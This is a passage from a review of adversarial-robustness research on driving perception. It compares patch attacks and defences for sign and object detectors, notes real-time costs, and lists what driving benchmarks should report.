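The results so far mainly concern attacks. An attack developed on small images can fool a car, but this does not show that defences developed the same way will protect one. REAP provides some evidence on defences, because Hingun and colleagues also trained each detector on attacked images. With real signs, this training reduced the success rate of small patches from 28–39% to 0.1–13%. Large patches still succeeded more than half the time on two of the three detectors.

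Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less here than it usually does on CIFAR-10. On the version of REAP with 100 types of sign, all three detectors scored at least as well on unaltered signs after adversarial training as before, although the paper's conclusion mentions a loss of about five points. Suspiciously, the adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of clean signs but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some patches, and it may have learned to associate patches with signs. They found no indication that faulty gradients were masking weaknesses, but call for more research before anyone relies on the result.

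The *AdROD* experiments show how narrow this protection can be. Wu, Guo and colleagues trained a detector on stop signs with patches and then attacked several kinds of object:

| Attacked object | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, trained on stop sign patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% |
| Car, fixed patch | 91.3% | 61.4% |
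| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% |

The training helped greatly with stop signs, including against attacks from other papers. It helped somewhat with cars and traffic lights but not with people. This resembles the results on CIFAR-10, where models resisted the kind of change they had trained on much better than other kinds.

Wu, Guo and colleagues propose a defence that needs no attacked images. It randomly generates ten slightly different detectors for each frame and combines their outputs. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 19.5% on stop signs and to 17.2% and 8.8% on people. When they designed attacks against the defence itself, success on stop signs rose only to 25.7%. RobustBench would exclude a comparable classifier because its rules don't allow random choices.

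A car also has to run its defence in real time. On an in-car computer, the undefended detector processed 66.9 frames per second and the full defence only 5.4. At 40 km/h, the car travels about 2 m between frames with the defence, compared with 17 cm without it. In the simulator, the defended car still stopped at every attacked sign, even at 5 frames per second. A version that needs less computation turns the extra detectors on only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, but at 40 km/h it occasionally reacted too late.

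Both of these studies trained detectors on visible patches, whereas CIFAR-10 models train on tiny changes to every pixel. Neither study measured whether training on such tiny changes helps against patches or makes a car safer. Researchers have also developed adversarial training for detectors more generally, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) cites several papers on robust detectors, including one on class-aware adversarial training. But none of the driving studies described here trained a detector with a method that ranks well on CIFAR-10 and then measured how the car drove, so the evidence that CIFAR-10 defences carry over to driving is indirect at best.

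Mądry and colleagues found that small networks with ordinary training were the most vulnerable to adversarial attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but a test on road scenes did not show the same pattern. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) studied networks that assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. Its images included Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken from cars, at 1,024 by 512 pixels. On Cityscapes, a network of 1.5 megabytes was about as robust to small changes in the image as one of 513 megabytes. The networks differed in more than size, so this doesn't prove that size is irrelevant, but a carmaker could not have used the CIFAR-10 finding to choose between them.

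Arnab and colleagues also found that one-step attacks on Cityscapes did more damage than iterative ones when the perturbation budget was large, the reverse of the usual result. They suggest that the dataset may be responsible. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published checks that treat such a result as a sign that the iterative attack is too weak. In the main comparison, the iterative attack also had to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer.

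### What a driving benchmark should report

Many recent studies still stop at an early stage of testing. Ji, Hu and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% for patches around the edges of signs, but they tested the patches on sign classifiers. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a digital attack that cut a 3D object detector's accuracy score from 29.8 to 2.6. The attacker would need to be able to edit the camera's images. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts patches on trucks in a driving simulator and runs a detector on pictures taken from several viewpoints. The simulator makes the scene more realistic, but the test doesn't measure whether the car crashes.

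Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that driving benchmarks report five kinds of result:

- **Perception.** How accurately the system detects, locates and tracks objects in clean, corrupted and attacked scenes.
- **Environment.** How performance falls as weather, light and visibility get worse, as a curve instead of a single score.
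- **Attacks.** The success rate, the perturbation budget, the number of queries, and whether the attack transfers, for attackers with and without access to the model.
- **Safety.** Collisions, time to collision, emergency braking, lane departures and human interventions, in a simulator where the car reacts to what it sees.
- **Practical limits.** Processing time, energy use, and compatibility with other sensors and backup systems.

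Gupta and Passerone also want researchers to state how many trials they ran, how they analysed the uncertainty, and which defences were active. They have proposed the benchmark but not built it. *AdROD* covers more of their list than the other driving studies here. It includes detection accuracy, attacks by informed opponents, processing time and simulated stops, but not bad weather or other sensors.

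The stop sign experiments suggest that a benchmark should report the attack's success rate at each distance, next to the miss rate for the unaltered object, so that readers can tell whether the detector would have missed the object without the attack. It should also state how long the car's software retains a detected object, because the same misses can be harmless in one car and dangerous in another.
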